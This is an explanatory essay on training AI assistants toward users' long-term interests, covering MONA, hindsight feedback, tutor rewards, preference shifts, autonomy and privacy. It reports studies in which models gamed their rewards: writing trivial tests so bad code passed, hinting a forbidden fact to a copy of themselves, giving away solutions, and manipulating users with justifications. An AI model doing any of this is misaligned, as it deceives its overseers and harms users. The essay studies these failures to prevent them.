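An overseer, either a person or another model, predicts how useful each action will be later. An AI trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training rewards it only for steps whose value the overseer can see.

The researchers tested this with a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so bad code could pass. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, because the reward for writing them did not depend on whether the program later passed. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

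A tutor could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its reward is a student's score on a June exam. Ordinary training would reinforce anything the tutor did from January onward that led to high scores, including persuading weak students to take an easier exam. Under MONA, the tutor would earn credit for a January lesson only if a teacher expected that lesson to help the student learn.

The drawback is that the tutor couldn't discover a method whose value no teacher could foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

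MONA also depends on foresight, which caused the trouble in Liang and colleagues' shop. An assistant can still earn approval by misleading the overseer in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix this kind of sycophancy. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They designed it for future AI whose plans people may not be able to understand.

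For that future, they argue against hindsight feedback and mention RLHS by name. In one experiment, a model had to summarize applications without revealing a particular fact, and a later decision depended on the summary. The researchers based approval on simulated outcomes, with a fixed copy of the model making the decision. The model learned to exploit the simulation even though training optimized only one step ahead. It hinted at the fact in its summaries, and the copy picked up the hints and made decisions that scored better.

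MONA becomes more like ordinary training as the overseer's approval depends more on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the open question of how much outcome information the overseer can use before MONA's protection disappears.

### How much of this does hindsight simulation answer?

Hindsight simulation removes the reward for giving users false beliefs about a product, as long as the simulated facts don't depend on what the assistant said, but an assistant can still be rewarded for changing what users want. Suppose an assistant persuades a shopper who wanted an 8K television that picture quality hardly matters. The shopper buys an ordinary set, learns exactly what it can do and still gives the assistant the highest rating.

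Liang and colleagues would have caught this in their utility scores, because they fixed each shopper's requirement in advance. A company that asks real customers how satisfied they are has no record of what they originally wanted unless it asks them before the conversation starts. Even then, it can't tell whether a customer who changed their mind learned something or gave in.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much an assistant changes a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences would develop with the assistant and under a baseline policy, then caps the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. These limits would slow Bob's conversion, but they would slow a good teacher too. Someone also has to choose the baseline, which can't be observed for a person who is already using the assistant.

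A better reply is to use outcomes that persuasion can't change. An assistant can convince a student that they understand fractions, but that won't raise their score on an unaided test. The objection about influence is therefore much stronger against later ratings of satisfaction or regret than against test scores. It also applies to momentary approval, since most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found came from ratings of very short exchanges.

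Developers can also learn from long-term outcomes without using them as a direct reward. For example, overseers could learn from trials which kinds of tutoring raise exam scores and use this to approve or reject individual replies. The AI tutor would then not be rewarded for hidden strategies, though it could still learn to give replies that only look like good tutoring.

### Better scores without better learning

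A test score is still a proxy for what a student has learned. If an exam covers five of a course's 20 topics, a tutor can raise scores by neglecting the other 15. The tutor can also raise the average score by losing students who would have scored low.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 students use a tutor, 50 stronger and 50 weaker. A new version teaches everyone slightly less and frustrates 30 of the weaker students so much that they stop using it.

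| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger students who stay | 50, averaging 80 | 50, averaging 78 |
| Weaker students who stay | 50, averaging 50 | 20, averaging 48 |
| Students who leave | None | 30, averaging 45 |
| Average among those who stay | 65 | 69.4 |
| Average among all 100 | 65 | 62.1 |

The company sees a gain of 4.4 points among its users, although every student did worse. It might miss the decline even if it measured improvement. If the stronger students started at 65 and the weaker ones at 45, the average improvement among those who stay rises from 10 points to 10.1.

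The company can avoid this mistake by counting everyone it offered the tutor to, as an intent-to-treat analysis does. But it then has to find and test the students who left, who have little reason to cooperate. A school can do this more easily, since it tests all its students anyway.

A developer can also make the reward itself harder to exploit. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor on how much a student improves, relative to how much room there was for improvement:

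Gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

Going from 40% to 70% gives a gain of 0.5, and so does going from 80% to 90%. A student who already knew the material adds no gain. If the student gets worse, the gain is just the drop in the success rate. A language model also checks the tutor, which must say only correct things and must not hand over the solution, even by leaving only a trivial step.

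These checks stop a tutor from simply giving away solutions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor gave away most of them when it was rewarded only for the student's success. A tutor may still give too much help in ways the judge doesn't detect, so developers need a measure that they don't use in training. For this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a separate model to score teaching quality. Training on success alone lowered the score from −0.2 to −2.8, while the version with the largest penalty for leaks scored 4.4.

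The risk also depends on how a developer uses the measure. A tutor that trains on an exam thousands of times has far more chances to exploit the exam's weaknesses than one whose developer uses the exam once a year to compare two versions.

### Whose judgment should count?

People also want conflicting things. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may take this as a request for more and refill the bowl just when the guest hopes it will disappear.

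They model a person browsing online as two selves. The impulsive self continues whenever an item is tempting. The considered self weighs the value of continuing against doing something else, but gets to decide only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. The considered self's expected benefit from a visit, and the expected length of that visit, are:

Benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

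Here v is the average value of an item while the considered self is interested, and W is the value of the time the item takes. After each item, q is the chance that the considered self still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive self is hooked. If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away.

With v at 3 and W at 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
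|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Both kinds of change in the middle rows lengthen the visit from about five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by 40%. A company that measures only visit length can't tell which kind it has made. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, but minimizing unwanted time would be a poor goal, because people who never visit have no unwanted time.

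Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for benefit leaves out the impulsive self's enjoyment because they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. That choice is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment rather than a finding from data.

Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

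The case for refusing is that Alice anticipated this. She made the rule when she was thinking about her health, and an assistant that always follows her latest instruction lets her override that rule whenever she is tempted. If she can't rely on the assistant to refuse, she loses a way of controlling her own behavior.

The case for ordering the food is that Alice has to live with the decision and knows more about her situation than the assistant does. She may have recovered since last spring, or her doctor may have changed the advice, so the assistant could be enforcing something she no longer wants. Current models are poor at noticing such changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of conversation in which life events changed a user's preferences. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were random, and adding memory tools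 didn't solve the problem.

When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a person's values with its own can disempower that person even if it aims to help. They add that users' approval of conversations in which Claude takes over their decisions might reflect a robust desire to defer.

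*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) takes a position between these two. It would hold chatbot companies to a fiduciary duty, the duty of a lawyer or trustee to put a client's interests first. It treats a fiduciary as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy, not as a moral authority. Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier request, then order the food if she still wanted it. She could also have chosen a stronger rule in advance, such as a one-hour wait.

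### Goals set by users, teachers and companies

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should have the right to say what a good life is. For assistants, the answer probably depends on the task.

Users have the best claim over their own lives, and they can change a goal they set themselves. But many will never set one, or will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

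A teacher can reasonably decide that students should practice algebra without seeing the answers, because the course has agreed aims and the teacher can see when a student is struggling. That authority doesn't extend beyond the course, so it wouldn't justify setting a student's assistant to discourage late-night chats with friends.

Companies have the weakest claim to define users' well-being, although they choose the defaults that most people keep. They know little about each user's life and earn money from use. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for well-being, notes that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward easy interactions that keep people engaged. A company that defines well-being for its users could easily settle on a definition that includes using its product. It would be safer for companies to pursue aims that almost every user would share, such as not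 being deceived, and let people choose the rest.

### The cost in privacy

Measuring how advice turned out requires tracking the person who received it, and that tracking could become extensive. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes looking for psychological signs in users' messages, such as the loss of thinking skills, and turning them into rewards for training. It also suggests changing an assistant's behavior in real time when the assistant detects that a user has crossed a threshold for unsafe behavior.

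A company that can detect when someone is becoming dependent can use that knowledge to help them or to sell them something. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from what they do over time, names surveillance and persuasion as risks. It also notes that users may feel uncomfortable with how much a system can infer about them, especially when the inferences are unflattering. It recommends explicit consent, user control over what the system collects and openness about how the results are used. Its system relied on platforms that guarantee private analysis or keep no data.

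Because of privacy protections, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only single conversations, so they couldn't see whether users who got advice in one chat expressed regret in a later one. The same protections would stop a company from noticing that its assistant had slowly changed what someone wanted.

Companies don't need to follow every user, however. About 3,200 paid volunteers could be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant used by millions. *HorizonBench* followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how planned life events changed their preferences. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and people who regret relying on an assistant may be the least willing to let its maker keep tracking them.
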